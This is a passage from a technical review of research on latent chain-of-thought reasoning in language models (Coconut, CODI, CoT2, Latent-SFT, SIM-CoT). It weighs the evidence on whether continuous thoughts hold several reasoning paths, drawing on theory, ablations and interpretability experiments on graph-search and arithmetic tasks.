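E wins by two to one. A model that reasons in writing would have to choose between A and B at the first step. If it chose at random at each fork and never went back, it would reach E one time in four.

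Suppose the annotated path for this question is S→B→E. The text for the first thought would name B, although the vector contains A and B with equal weight. A reader could work out from the links in the question that A is reachable, but not that the model is still searching from it.

The second thought holds the end points of paths, not the paths themselves, so it does not record whether the search reached D through A or through B. This keeps the representation compact, because routes that meet at a node share one entry in the sum, while the number of routes through a graph can grow exponentially with its size.

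Not every problem allows such merging. Gozeten and colleagues study a puzzle in which the solver puts a plus or minus sign before each number in a list to make the total as small as possible without going below zero. They prove that a one-layer transformer can solve it with CoT2, but their construction stores each of the 2ᵏ possible partial sums after *k* numbers in a separate part of the vector, so twenty numbers would require over a million parts.

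### How many steps this saves

Zhu and colleagues prove that a single set of weights gives the right answer for every graph up to a chosen size, as long as the number of continuous thoughts is at least the graph's diameter, the most links needed to get from any node to another it can reach. For a transformer of fixed depth that writes out its reasoning, the best known method needs on the order of *n*² steps, where *n* is the number of nodes. An average ProsQA graph has 23 nodes, so *n*² is 529, while the solution is about four links long. These estimates leave out constant factors, so the real ratio of written steps to continuous thoughts could be quite different.

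The comparison is also with the best written method known so far. Nobody has shown that written reasoning needs that many steps, and Zhu and colleagues leave such a proof to future work.

Later theoretical work finds advantages to both latent and written reasoning. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) argues that latent reasoning keeps exploration broad, while written reasoning commits early, which helps it calculate exactly. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), written reasoning can do approximate counting and sampling because it has randomness, which Coconut's thoughts lack.

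### What small trained models learned

Zhu and colleagues tested whether training produces a similar solution. They used Coconut to train a two-layer transformer from scratch on ProsQA problems that take three or four steps, with a separate token for each node. The model was almost always right, whereas guessing would be right 50% of the time. Models of the same size that reasoned in writing or answered immediately solved about 75% of the problems, and a 12-layer model that reasoned in writing solved 83%.

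They then took the dot product of each thought with every node's embedding. The table gives the averages from one of three training runs, all of which had similar results. After n thoughts, the "frontier" nodes are those exactly n links from the start, and the "optimal" nodes are the frontier nodes that lead to the target.

| Nodes | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
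| Not reachable so far | −0.37 | −0.26 | −0.09 | −0.25 |
| Reachable | 3.59 | 1.55 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Frontier | 5.09 | 2.69 | 2.11 | 2.27 |
| Optimal | 6.41 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 9.48 |

The clear gap between reachable and unreachable nodes fits the construction, but the weights are far from equal. Nodes from earlier steps lose weight, while the optimal nodes increasingly have the most. By the fourth thought, the optimal nodes' average is over four times the frontier average. The frontier group includes the optimal nodes, so its average would be 2.27 if a quarter of its nodes were optimal and the others had almost no weight. Zhu and colleagues report that the non-optimal frontier nodes do have more weight than nodes off the frontier. Even so, the averages are better evidence of several paths in the first two thoughts than in the last.

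The model probably favors the optimal nodes because its training data always show the shortest path. Zhu and colleagues therefore also trained a version to predict a random frontier node at each stage. It was about as accurate as the original and searched similarly. The original model had thus learned something close to breadth-first search (exploring all branches one level at a time) from examples that each showed a single path.

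An independent project, *linear steerability in continuous chain of thought reasoning 1*, added the embedding of an unreachable node to an early thought of this trained model. The search then continued from that node as well, and when the addition was strong enough, the wrong target received more weight than the correct one. This suggests that later thoughts build on what the sum contains. The author spent only about 20 hours on the project, found that results varied widely between graphs, and examined the weights in the thoughts but not the model's final answers.

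### Interference

The same project found that the trained node embeddings overlap, and that some unreachable nodes have noticeable weight even without intervention. The hand-built network avoids this by making all its embeddings exactly orthogonal. A space of *d* dimensions can hold only *d* mutually orthogonal directions, so the theorem requires *d* to grow in proportion to the vocabulary. The construction uses three blocks, each at least as large as the vocabulary, one for the thought's content and two for copies. For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, it would need vectors of more than 150,000 numbers, while GPT-2 small uses vectors of 768.

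Zhu and colleagues suggest that almost orthogonal directions could serve the same purpose in fewer dimensions. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the number of such directions grows exponentially with the dimension, though they interfere with each other somewhat.

A calculation with random directions shows how nodes become harder to detect as more are added to one vector. Two random unit vectors in *d* dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√*d* in size, or 0.036 for *d* = 768. If a vector is an equal sum of *k* nodes, scaled to unit length, its dot product with each node in the sum is about 1/√*k*. This is the signal. Its dot product with a node outside the sum is noise, made up of *k* small overlaps that are each scaled by 1/√*k* and partly cancel, so its size is typically about 1/√*d* however large *k* is. The ratio of signal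 to noise is therefore √(*d*/*k*). In a 768-dimensional vector, the signal is 11 times the typical noise for 6 nodes, 2.8 times for 100 nodes, and no larger than the noise for 768.

New nodes are even easier to lose because they enter the sum with low weights. If all 36 links of an average ProsQA graph started from nodes already reached, each link would add its target with a weight of only 1/(36√3), or about 0.016. That is less than half the typical interference, so no cutoff could reliably separate new nodes from noise. An absent node that passed the filter would get full weight, and the next run would also search from it.

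*The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives a general form of this trade-off for features that share a vector. If *k* features are active at once, the number of features that *d* dimensions can keep distinct is exponential in *d*/*k*. Doubling *k* therefore halves the exponent.

Gozeten and colleagues derive a minimum dimension for paths in particular. Suppose a vector holds an average of *B* states out of *v* possible ones, and a reader has to identify all *B* even after an error of size δ in the vector. Each possible set of states then needs a ball of radius δ to itself, and all these balls must fit inside a ball of radius 1 + δ. Comparing volumes gives

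(number of ways to choose *B* states from *v*) ≤ ((1 + δ)/δ)ᵈ,

and so *d* must be at least about *B* log(*v*/*B*) / log(2/δ). For eight states out of 50,257 and an error of 0.1, the minimum is 24 dimensions, far below GPT-2's 768. However, this is only a lower limit, and it doesn't guarantee that a network can learn to write or read such a vector. The tolerance also has to shrink as *B* grows, because exchanging one of *B* equally weighted states moves the average by at most 2/*B*.

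Gozeten and colleagues showed the effect of dimension in experiments with the plus-and-minus puzzle. With four numbers, there are 16 ways to place the signs. They trained small two-layer models to hold the average of the partial sums along 1, 4, 8 or all 16 of these sign placements. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Sign patterns tracked | 16 dimensions | 24 dimensions | 32 dimensions |
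|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (written reasoning) | 55.5 | 70.4 | 84.9 |
| 4 | 64.2 | 88.3 | 99.0 |
| 8 | 67.4 | 95.8 | 99.1 |
| 16 | 55.3 | 96.6 | 98.9 |

With 16 dimensions, the model does best when it tracks 8 paths, and tracking all of them is no better than tracking one. With 24 dimensions, it does best when it tracks all of them. With 32, it does about equally well tracking 4, 8 or 16.

A separate measurement on a one-layer model with 32 dimensions confirmed that it spread its probability over several sums. After one, two and three numbers, there are 2, 4 and 8 possible sign patterns, and the entropy of the model's distribution, a measure of its spread, was 0.69, 1.37 and 1.96. Equal spreads over that many options would give 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Each token here stands for one partial sum, so differences in wording cannot explain the spread. But these models were explicitly trained to hold several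 paths, unlike Coconut and CODI models.

### Why training on one path could still produce several

*Emergence of Superposition*, a second paper by Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), analyses why a model can learn to represent several possible next nodes at once, even though Coconut trains it on only one path per question. Finding the right branch requires looking ahead through the whole graph, which is hard to learn, while finding all the nodes one link further on requires only local search. A model that has learned only local search has no basis for picking out the right branch, so its best prediction is to give some weight to each, and in Coconut the whole mixture can pass to the next run.

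The proof follows one number, μ, during training. It measures how strongly the thought attends to links that leave nodes already in the sum. Let *K* be the number of nodes reached so far, and let *m*ᵥ be the number of links into node *v* from those nodes. The model's score for *v* as the next node is

(1/√*K*) × (*r*ᵥ + μ*m*ᵥ),

where *r*ᵥ is 1 if the search has already reached *v* and 0 otherwise. Under training, μ changes at a rate proportional to

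*m*\* − *F*(μ),

where *m*\* is the number of such links into the correct node and *F*(μ) is the average of *m* over all nodes, weighted by the model's current predictions. As μ grows, the predictions shift towards nodes with many incoming links and *F* rises. If some other node has more incoming links than the correct one, *F* eventually catches up with *m*\*, and μ settles at a finite value.

In the small graph above, E is the correct node at the step to the second thought. E has one incoming link from the nodes reached so far, and D has two. At μ = 0 the average *F* is 0.81, which is below 1, so μ grows until *F* equals 1, at about μ = 0.89. In the new thought, C and E then have a weight of 0.51 each, D has 1.02 and X has 0. Although E is the correct node in every training example for this graph, C has the same weight because nothing local distinguishes them, and D, a dead end, has twice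 as much.

If the correct node has the most incoming links, or if the loss rewards all reachable nodes equally, μ grows without limit. Zhu and colleagues argue that a bounded μ preserves the alternatives, because with a very large μ the model would commit to whichever node had the most incoming links. In their simplified model, though, any positive μ gives some weight to every node one link further on, so these extra nodes would appear even without the bound. The bound affects how evenly the model treats them.

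A two-layer model with ordinary attention behaved much as the analysis predicts. During the first training stage, the gap in attention scores between frontier links and other links rose and levelled off near 60 after about 125 epochs (passes through the data). The gap kept growing with a variant of the loss that rewards all reachable nodes. In the second stage, the model also learned to favour frontier links at its third and fourth thoughts, before it had been trained with more than two thoughts. Its final accuracy was 96.2%.

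To simplify the problem, the proof assumes that the first layer has already learned to copy sources and targets. The second layer has no feed-forward part, uses linear attention instead of softmax and has a fixed value matrix, so only μ is learned at this stage. Embeddings are orthonormal, training shuffles the node labels so that names give no clues, and learning proceeds in infinitely small steps. The analysis of each stage also assumes that the previous thought is an equal sum of all reachable nodes. But it predicts thoughts with unequal weights, as C and D show, so the result of one stage does not exactly meet the assumption of the next. A separate theorem shows that the search still expands correctly from unequal weights, but it does not cover how μ develops in that case.

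### From graphs to language

Zhu and colleagues' construction shows that one vector can hold several paths and that a small network can use them to solve a problem faster than any known method that writes out its reasoning. It does not show that language models trained on text do this. Graph search is an unusually favourable case because every state is one token with its own embedding, and every possible next step is already in the prompt, so the network only has to look it up.

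In ordinary text, a step such as "every brimpus is a lempus" takes several tokens, and the model has no ready-made embedding for the whole step. Arithmetic is also difficult because a thought that contains both the 30 and the 40 from Carmen's problem is useful only if later layers can add them. If the thought contains partial results from two different methods, those layers must apply a different operation to each without mixing them up. A pretrained model may also have learned enough about likely solutions to pick a branch early, which leaves less need to keep the others.

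## Whether trained models hold several paths and use them

Hao and colleagues concluded that Coconut had taught GPT-2 to search several branches of a ProsQA graph at once. Later studies repeated their measurements with better controls, or removed the continuous thoughts to see whether the answers changed. Most of these studies found no such search in pretrained language models. The clearest signs of it come from very small models trained from scratch.

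### Coconut's node probabilities

Hao and colleagues examined what a thought contained by stopping the latent reasoning early, switching the model back to text and looking at what it was about to write. Most steps in ProsQA have the form "Every brimpus is a lempus", so after *k* thoughts a researcher can supply the word "Every" and read the probability of each category that might follow. An invented name takes several tokens, so its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

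In the question about Tom, the candidates after one thought are his two categories, terpus and dumpus. After two thoughts they include brimpus, fompus and gerpus. A breadth-first search would at first give several candidates a noticeable probability and later favour the nodes that lead to the target. Hao and colleagues saw a similar pattern. After the first thought, one node had most of the probability and two others had some. After the second, the leading node had even more. They interpreted the early spread as a sign that one vector held several paths, and the later concentration as a sign that the model was dropping dead ends.

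Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that this analysis never identifies the leading node, which in their own tests is the model's final answer. On that reading, the model's answer was nearly settled by the first thought, and the leftover probability on other nodes did not reflect an ongoing search. They also note that Coconut's training includes many examples in which written steps follow a few thoughts. The model would therefore be expected to continue in writing from any point, and its ability to do so doesn't show that it needs those steps to reach the answer.

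### Counting paths in word problems

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, tried to count the paths directly, using ordinary word problems instead of graphs. Like CoT2, their method, Latent-SFT, feeds back a probability-weighted mixture of token embeddings instead of the raw hidden state.

In the first phase of training, an encoder compresses every two or four tokens of a written solution into one mixture, and the language model has to write the rest of the solution from the mixtures so far. In the second, the model learns to produce the mixtures itself from the question, with random noise in the targets to keep it from memorising them. With two tokens per thought, Llama-3.2-1B solves 52.4% of GSM8k-Aug problems using about 13 thoughts, compared with 49.4% using about 70 written tokens. A version that feeds back raw hidden states solves 41.1%.

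Deng and colleagues then took problems with several known solutions and measured how strongly each thought's token probabilities supported each solution. They summarise this as an effective number of parallel paths, which rises as the support spreads more evenly across solutions, and treat anything above 1.7 as significant. Most problems exceeded 1.7, and the average was three to four. On average, the second most likely path was more than 0.6 times as probable as the most likely one.

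These figures are hard to interpret because different solutions to one problem share many of their numbers. In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, the annotated path and an alternative both include 20 × 0.5 = 10 and 10 × 10/100 = 1. A thought that gives "10" a high probability supports both, even if the model is following only one. A thought that stands for four tokens also has to give several tokens a sizeable probability, and some of those will occur in other solutions. A useful check would be to score the thoughts against solutions that share no numbers with the annotated path, such as the one in Carmen's problem that uses 45 minutes for three crossword-and-sudoku pairs. The path count also describes only what the mixtures contain, not whether the answer would change if one of the alternatives were removed.

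### Trajectories that spread out

In *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026) studied how thoughts move from one step to the next. They took GPT-2 models trained with Coconut and CODI, ran them on all 8,792 GSM8K problems, and projected the six thoughts from each problem onto two dimensions. CODI's thoughts form two dense groups, while Coconut's start near the centre and spread outward. From this they infer that Coconut keeps all its reasoning trajectories going at once and that CODI converges.

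The projection doesn't support that inference. Each point is one thought from one problem, so the spread shows that thoughts from *different* problems move farther apart. One would expect this if they come to hold different intermediate results, even with only a single path in each thought.

Their other evidence is the logarithm of the ratio between the lengths of successive steps. They read positive values as a sign that the model is exploring several candidates. For Coconut, the value rises sharply above zero at the third thought. However, they also find that the step from the second thought to the third is unusually short, and a return to normal length after one short step produces the same spike. If three successive steps had lengths of 10, 4 and 10, the logarithm would go from −0.9 to +0.9 even if the model were exploring only one candidate. Duraipandian and colleagues say that linking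 these values to reasoning would take further causal tests.

The spike disappears in a Coconut model trained with SIM-CoT's auxiliary decoder. One proposed explanation is that supervising each thought with the text of one step replaces exploration with a fixed transition. The spike's disappearance supports this explanation only if the spike indicated exploration in the first place.

### A control without the loop

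If feeding thoughts back into the model produces the search pattern, a model without that loop should not show it. Aswal and colleagues trained such a model from GPT-2. It uses the same question format and staged removal of written steps as Coconut, but its six thought positions contain fixed learned vectors instead of the model's own hidden states. The model can still compute at those positions, layer by layer, but it cannot feed the result of one run into the next.

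They applied Hao and colleagues' test to every ProsQA test question with at least two candidate nodes at the relevant depth. In the table, "spread" is the entropy of the candidates' probabilities divided by its maximum, so 0 means that one candidate has all the probability and 1 means that all candidates are equally likely. "Correct" is the percentage of questions in which the most likely candidate leads to the target.

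| Thoughts so far | Spread, Coconut | Spread, control | Correct, Coconut | Correct, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 63.8 | 65.1 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 65.1 | 64.9 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 63.2 | 71.6 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 85.2 | 88.6 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 92.9 | 97.3 |

Both models show an early spread followed by concentration on the right nodes, and the pattern is at least as clear in the control. Aswal and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B. The loop therefore can't be the cause of the pattern.

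The order of training matters more. Another variant kept the loop but drew 30% of its training updates from stages other than the current one. This reversed the pattern in GPT-2. The most likely candidate was correct for 90.7% of questions with no thoughts and for 70.9% after four thoughts.

The early rows of the table are also weaker evidence than they look. With zero or one thought, the candidates together had less than 1% of the total probability in both Coconut and the control. The spread of 0.43 to 0.51 measures only how the models divided that small share.

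The control might also represent several nodes at its thought positions, computing them in its layers rather than through the loop. Its results therefore don't rule out every form of parallel representation, though they do rule out Hao and colleagues' explanation of the pattern.

### Answering graph questions without thoughts

Removing the thoughts tests the third premise, that the extra content affects the answer, more directly. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) fine-tuned four pretrained models with Coconut on ProsQA. They then deleted the thoughts and checked which of the two possible answers named in each question the model gave the higher probability. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

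| Model | Written reasoning | Coconut | Coconut, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 85.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 72.7 | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 85.0 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The largest loss is one percentage point. Dilgren and Wiegreffe got a similar result by stopping the latent reasoning after zero to five of its six thoughts and finding the point from which the model's answer no longer changed. On ProsQA and on PrOntoQA, a logic dataset with fewer false trails, Coconut and CODI models almost never needed any thoughts to reach their final answer. Models that reasoned in writing needed between 47% and 98% of their steps.

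Coconut's advantage on ProsQA still needs explaining. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's replication, GPT-2 reached 98.0% accuracy when trained with Coconut and 76.0% when trained to answer immediately. But only Coconut's training included the written solutions, which it used in its early stages.

To make the comparison fair, they trained single models to answer immediately, reason in writing or reason in continuous thoughts, depending on a marker after the question. With training equal across the three modes, Coconut's thoughts gave no advantage over immediate answers on ProsQA, and CODI's made a difference of at most 0.4 percentage points. For GPT-2, immediate answers and continuous thoughts both still beat written reasoning by six to seven points. The benefit on ProsQA seems to come from training on the solutions, not from the extra computation when the model answers a question.

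If the thoughts do not find the answer, the model must find it while reading the question. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked for signs of this with the logit lens. At each reasoning position, they compared the probabilities of the correct next node, its wrong neighbours, the target and all other nodes. In a GPT-2 that reasons in writing, the correct next node is the most probable at the early steps, and the target is the most probable only at the last. In the Coconut model, the target is the most probable at every position. They describe this as a shortcut, in which the model works out the answer in one run and then copies it from thought to thought.

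Aswal and colleagues found further support for this in how little the thoughts change. They fitted functions to predict each thought from earlier ones, and on ProsQA none did meaningfully better than assuming the next Coconut thought would be a copy of the last. A breadth-first search would instead add new nodes at every step.

There may be exceptions. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found 17 of 500 test questions that the fine-tuned GPT-2 answered correctly with its thoughts and incorrectly without them. On these, the target had only about 25% to 35% of the probability during the latent reasoning, while nodes that were neither on the correct path nor next to it had about 70%. The model had not settled on an answer early in these cases, so its thoughts may have helped it reach the answer, though nobody has shown that they did so by searching.

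### Arithmetic, where the thoughts matter

The result is different for arithmetic. The next table shows the accuracy of four GPT-2 models before and after Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts.

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts removed | GSM8k | GSM8k, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Control without the loop | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
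| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

Coconut loses more than three quarters of its accuracy on GSM8k, and CODI loses more than a third. Llama-3.2-1B also loses accuracy, from 33.2% to 12.1% with Coconut and from 44.6% to 23.5% with CODI.

Removing thoughts can harm a model just because it has never had to work without them, so the researchers also tried transplanting them. They ran a model on one question and saved its hidden states. Then they ran it on a second question with a different answer, replaced some of the hidden states with the saved ones, and measured how far the output moved towards that of the first run. In the GPT-2 models trained with Coconut and CODI on arithmetic, transplanting all six thoughts moved the output further than transplanting any other part, including the whole question. On ProsQA, transplanting the thoughts didn't move the output towards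 that of the first run, while transplanting the question's hidden states moved it about 90% of the way for Coconut. The arithmetic result held for CODI on Llama-3.2-1B but not for Coconut on the same model, where transplanting the thoughts had almost no effect.

To locate the influence within each vector, they then calculated which small changes to each thought would most affect the model's loss on the correct answer, and kept the directions that accounted for 95% of this sensitivity. For Coconut on GSM8k, that took about 127 of the 768 dimensions. Deleting these directions from the thoughts lowered accuracy, but deleting the same number of random directions did not. On ProsQA, about 12 dimensions were enough, and they made up less than 3% of a thought's length. Even where thoughts matter, much of the vector has little effect on the answer.

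The model's arithmetic therefore depends on its thoughts, but not necessarily on several paths in them. Aswal and colleagues used the logit lens to count how often a single thought showed two or more different intermediate results from the annotated solution. They found this in 10.7% of Coconut's thoughts and 12.6% of CODI's. The rate was 23.1% for the control without the loop, and 7.5% even for a GPT-2 trained only on written reasoning when they gave it thought positions. Moreover, the intermediate results counted, such as the 30 and the 40 in Carmen's problem, belong to one solution, so finding two of them in a thought doesn't show that it holds two paths.

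Other work confirms that models use intermediate results from the expected solution. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe a 2025 analysis by Cywiński and colleagues of a CODI model based on Llama-3.2-1B. On three-step problems, the model's third and fifth thoughts store the first two intermediate results, and replacing those thoughts shows that the model needs them to answer correctly. This supports the third premise for content that a decoder trained on the annotated path would be expected to report, but it doesn't show whether the model uses anything that such a decoder would miss.

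Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer GSM8k-Aug problems immediately, after continuous thoughts, and after written reasoning. Compared with immediate answers, Coconut's thoughts raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points with Llama-3.2-1B and lowered it by 0.3 with GPT-2, while CODI's thoughts lowered it by 2.4 points with Llama and raised it by 5.9 with GPT-2. Written reasoning beat Coconut by 19 and 29 points. A Coconut model also trained to answer immediately therefore gains almost nothing from its thoughts. Coconut's fall from 35.7% to 7.7% measures how much that particular model had come to rely on its thoughts, and overstates how much they add to what GPT-2 can do.

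### What pretrained models do with mixed tokens

Some methods skip latent training and feed mixtures of tokens to an ordinary language model. In Soft Thinking, for example, each mixture is weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If the model could use such mixtures to follow several continuations, its internal states should differ from those of a model that reads a single token at each step.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested this on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, using 500 competition-style maths problems. At every fiftieth step they replaced the mixture with its single most likely token and compared the hidden states. The average cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. In the middle layers, the logit lens gave almost identical predictions with the mixture and with the single token.

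Much of this similarity comes from the inputs. The mixtures had an average entropy of only 0.18 nats, equivalent to about 1.2 equally likely tokens, so most were already close to a single token. When the model did spread probability over several tokens, they were usually punctuation marks or prepositions. A mixture of "(" and "{", for example, reflects uncertainty about notation and isn't evidence that the model represents alternative solutions.

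The researchers therefore forced stronger mixtures by giving the top 3, 10 or 15 tokens equal weight. Even so, by the middle layers the hidden states became almost the same as those for the single most likely token. Accuracy also fell from 97.1% with ordinary tokens to 94.0% with equal mixtures of three, and solutions grew from about 4,300 tokens to 5,400.

To find out why models commit to one token, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave equal mixtures of random tokens to Pythia-1B, including snapshots saved throughout its training. In the finished model, the entropy of the logit lens's predictions drops sharply in the last layers. In a copy with random weights, it stays near its maximum. The drop develops gradually during training. They conclude that models learn to commit to one token because they are trained to predict a single next token.

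This explains why mixtures do little for a model that has never trained on them. It applies less to Latent-SFT, which trains the model on mixtures so that it can use them. Even when the last layer's prediction is narrow, the model could still hold alternatives in earlier layers, or in directions that the output layer ignores.

### Small models trained from scratch

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did find alternatives in models that had no pretraining. They trained small transformers on Zhu and colleagues' simplified ProsQA, with a vocabulary of 40 tokens. At the intermediate thoughts of a two-layer model, the correct next node had the most probability, but its wrong neighbours also had a substantial share. The same was true when the model first learned to solve the task in writing, though the neighbours' share was slightly smaller.

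These models also depend on their thoughts. In one run, removing them cut a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. Averaged over three runs, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 30.9%. Both results are well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two named answers, so removing the thoughts must do more than take information away. It probably also puts the model in a situation its training never covered, so the drop exaggerates how much the thoughts contribute.

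The effect weakens as models get deeper. The table gives average accuracy over three runs, with and without thoughts. In the middle column, every vector has 768 numbers. In the last column, the researchers narrowed the deeper models to keep the total at about 15 million parameters.

| Layers | Width 768: with / without thoughts | About 15M parameters: with / without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0 / 30.9 | 96.0 / 30.9 (width 768) |
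| 4 | 96.9 / 33.2 | 91.8 / 39.7 (width 544) |
| 8 | 83.4 / 67.9 | 81.6 / 73.2 (width 384) |
| 12 | 71.7 / 54.4 | 72.4 / 70.0 (width 320) |

In the middle column, eight- and twelve-layer models do about equally badly at full width, so narrowness cannot be the main reason for their lower accuracy. This weakens Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' argument, based on the last column, that width matters more than depth.

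Their two-layer models provide better evidence that vector width matters. Accuracy rises from 67.1% with 128 numbers per vector to 75.4% with 256, 91.6% with 384 and 96.7% with 768. Extra layers don't make up for a narrow vector. With 64 numbers per vector, going from two layers to twelve raises accuracy only from 64.9% to 68.3%.

The hand-built network for graph search needs three blocks, each as large as the vocabulary, or about 120 numbers for 40 tokens. A trained model with 128 numbers has enough room for that solution but doesn't find it, and it loses only 6.5 percentage points when its thoughts are removed. Training seems to need several times the space the construction needs, perhaps because learned embeddings overlap and interfere.

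In their main discussion, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute the shortcut in the fine-tuned GPT-2, which has 12 layers, to pretraining and say that adding layers does not lead to shortcuts. Their repeated runs, however, suggest that depth also plays a part. The average gap between accuracy with and without thoughts shrinks from 65 points with two layers to 15 with eight and 17 with twelve, though the twelve-layer figure varies enormously between runs. In the deeper models, the logit lens also shows the target appearing early, with no sign of intermediate steps, as it does in the fine-tuned GPT-2. One plausible reason is that a deep network can follow several links while it reads the question, whereas a two-layer network has to spread the work over several passes.

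### How far the negative results reach

Most of the readings that found no superposition looked for it among tokens. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues define it as a distribution over possible continuations "in token space", and Aswal and colleagues also rely on the model's output layer. A whole strategy might have its own direction that matches no token, and these tests would miss it. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that useful parallel reasoning would combine strategies, not individual tokens.

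This objection is weak for ProsQA. Removing a thought removes everything in it, whatever the format, and the fine-tuned models answered almost as well afterwards. The thoughts may hold alternative paths in a form that nobody has read, but the models' answers barely depend on them. The objection is much stronger for arithmetic, where the thoughts do affect the answer and the logit lens reveals only part of what they contain. Aswal and colleagues can identify which directions in a thought have the most influence, but acknowledge that their method does not show what those directions mean.

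They also note that a model may switch to another circuit when its thoughts are removed, so good performance without them does not show that it normally ignores them. Their mixed-stage Coconut model may be an example. Removing its thoughts raises its GSM8k accuracy from 30.8% to 39.1%, close to the 41.9% of a GPT-2 that reasons in writing. A likely explanation is that the mixed stages preserved its ability to write out steps, and that it does so when its thoughts are removed.

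Two experiments on ordinary Coconut with ProsQA avoid this problem by leaving the thoughts in place. The first amplified the 12 or so most influential directions by factors of up to 100. At high factors, this changed far more answers than amplifying random directions did, so the thoughts can affect the answer. The second was the transplant experiment, in which thoughts from a different question failed to shift the answer, though a finer breakdown by type of network component found a small effect from the thoughts. Together, these results suggest that the thoughts influence the answer somewhat in normal use, but far less than the question does. Neither experiment reproduces normal use exactly, since the first inflates part of the vector and the second combines hidden states from two questions.

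It remains unclear whether these results hold at larger scale. The models with latent training in these studies have at most 1.7 billion parameters, apart from two Latent-SFT models with 3 and 7 billion, and the tests on QwQ-32B involved no latent training. ProsQA may also be too easy to require a search through continuous thoughts, since its solutions take only three to six steps and a 12-layer model can apparently find most of them while reading the question. A graph with much longer routes would be a fairer test, because at some point the model would have too few layers to find the solution that way.

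If pretraining on text is what teaches models to commit to one token, a large model that learned to reason in vectors from the start might keep more alternatives open. Results from models trained from scratch are consistent with this, but the ones that clearly relied on their thoughts were small, with two to four layers and a vocabulary of 40 tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe expect that models which learn latent reasoning during pretraining would also be harder to read with tools such as the logit lens. Current methods may therefore be especially likely to miss multiple paths in the models that most probably hold them.

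## What a decoder learns from the text of one path

The argument's fourth premise is that a decoder trained on the text of one path does not output the other content of a thought. Much of this follows from the training loss alone, regardless of what a particular model contains.

### How SIM-CoT trains its decoder

SIM-CoT adds the decoder to Coconut or CODI during training and leaves the reasoning loop unchanged. Let *z*ₖ be the thought for the *k*-th written step. Coconut uses two vectors for each thought, and *z*ₖ denotes the pair.

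The decoder's input begins with *z*ₖ, in the place where a word's embedding would normally go, and continues with the tokens of the annotated step. At each position the decoder predicts the next token. During training it always sees the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else, a practice known as teacher forcing. If the step consists of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃ and so on, the step loss is

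−log *q*(*y*₁ | *z*ₖ) − log *q*(*y*₂ | *z*ₖ, *y*₁) − log *q*(*y*₃ | *z*ₖ, *y*₁, *y*₂) − …,

where *q* is the probability that the decoder gives to each token. A second loss, the answer loss, measures in the same way how well the reasoning model predicts the answer after its last thought. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two:

λ₁ × (step losses for all thoughts) + λ₂ × (answer loss).

The gradient of the step loss passes back through the decoder into the thought, and then into the reasoning model's weights. If the decoder cannot produce "10 × 3 = 30" from the first thought in Carmen's problem, training adjusts both the decoder and how the model produces that thought. The gradient of the answer loss does not pass through the decoder, so Wei and colleagues can discard the decoder after training.

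The training collapse that SIM-CoT is meant to prevent can be abrupt. Coconut's accuracy generally rose as the number of latent steps increased from one to four, but fell to 12.5% with five. In a failed five-step model, the thoughts were almost identical, with an average distance of 4.2 between them, compared with 28.3 in a model that had not collapsed and 32.8 in one trained with the decoder. The logit lens showed numbers in the failed model's thoughts but almost no operators such as + and −. The table gives accuracy on GSM8k for models trained with and without the decoder.

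| Model | Method | Without decoder | With decoder | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 36.6 | 44.8 | 42.7 |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 42.0 | 42.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coconut | 33.2 | 42.2 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CODI | 52.7 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | CODI | 60.8 | 62.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CODI | 61.1 | 64.1 | 71.7 |

For CODI on Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the 1B decoder with a 3B or 8B one lowered accuracy to about 50%, which is worse than using no decoder. Wei and colleagues suggest that the larger decoders' internal representations fit the smaller model poorly. A stronger decoder might also be able to write the right step from a vaguer thought, so training would do less to make the thought explicit.

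### Three other ways to tie thoughts to text

*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) classifies SIM-CoT as strong supervision because its loss applies to each thought. Coconut and CODI count as weak supervision because their losses reach the thoughts only through later text or a single hidden state. Other methods with strong supervision differ in which component produces the text and what input that component receives.

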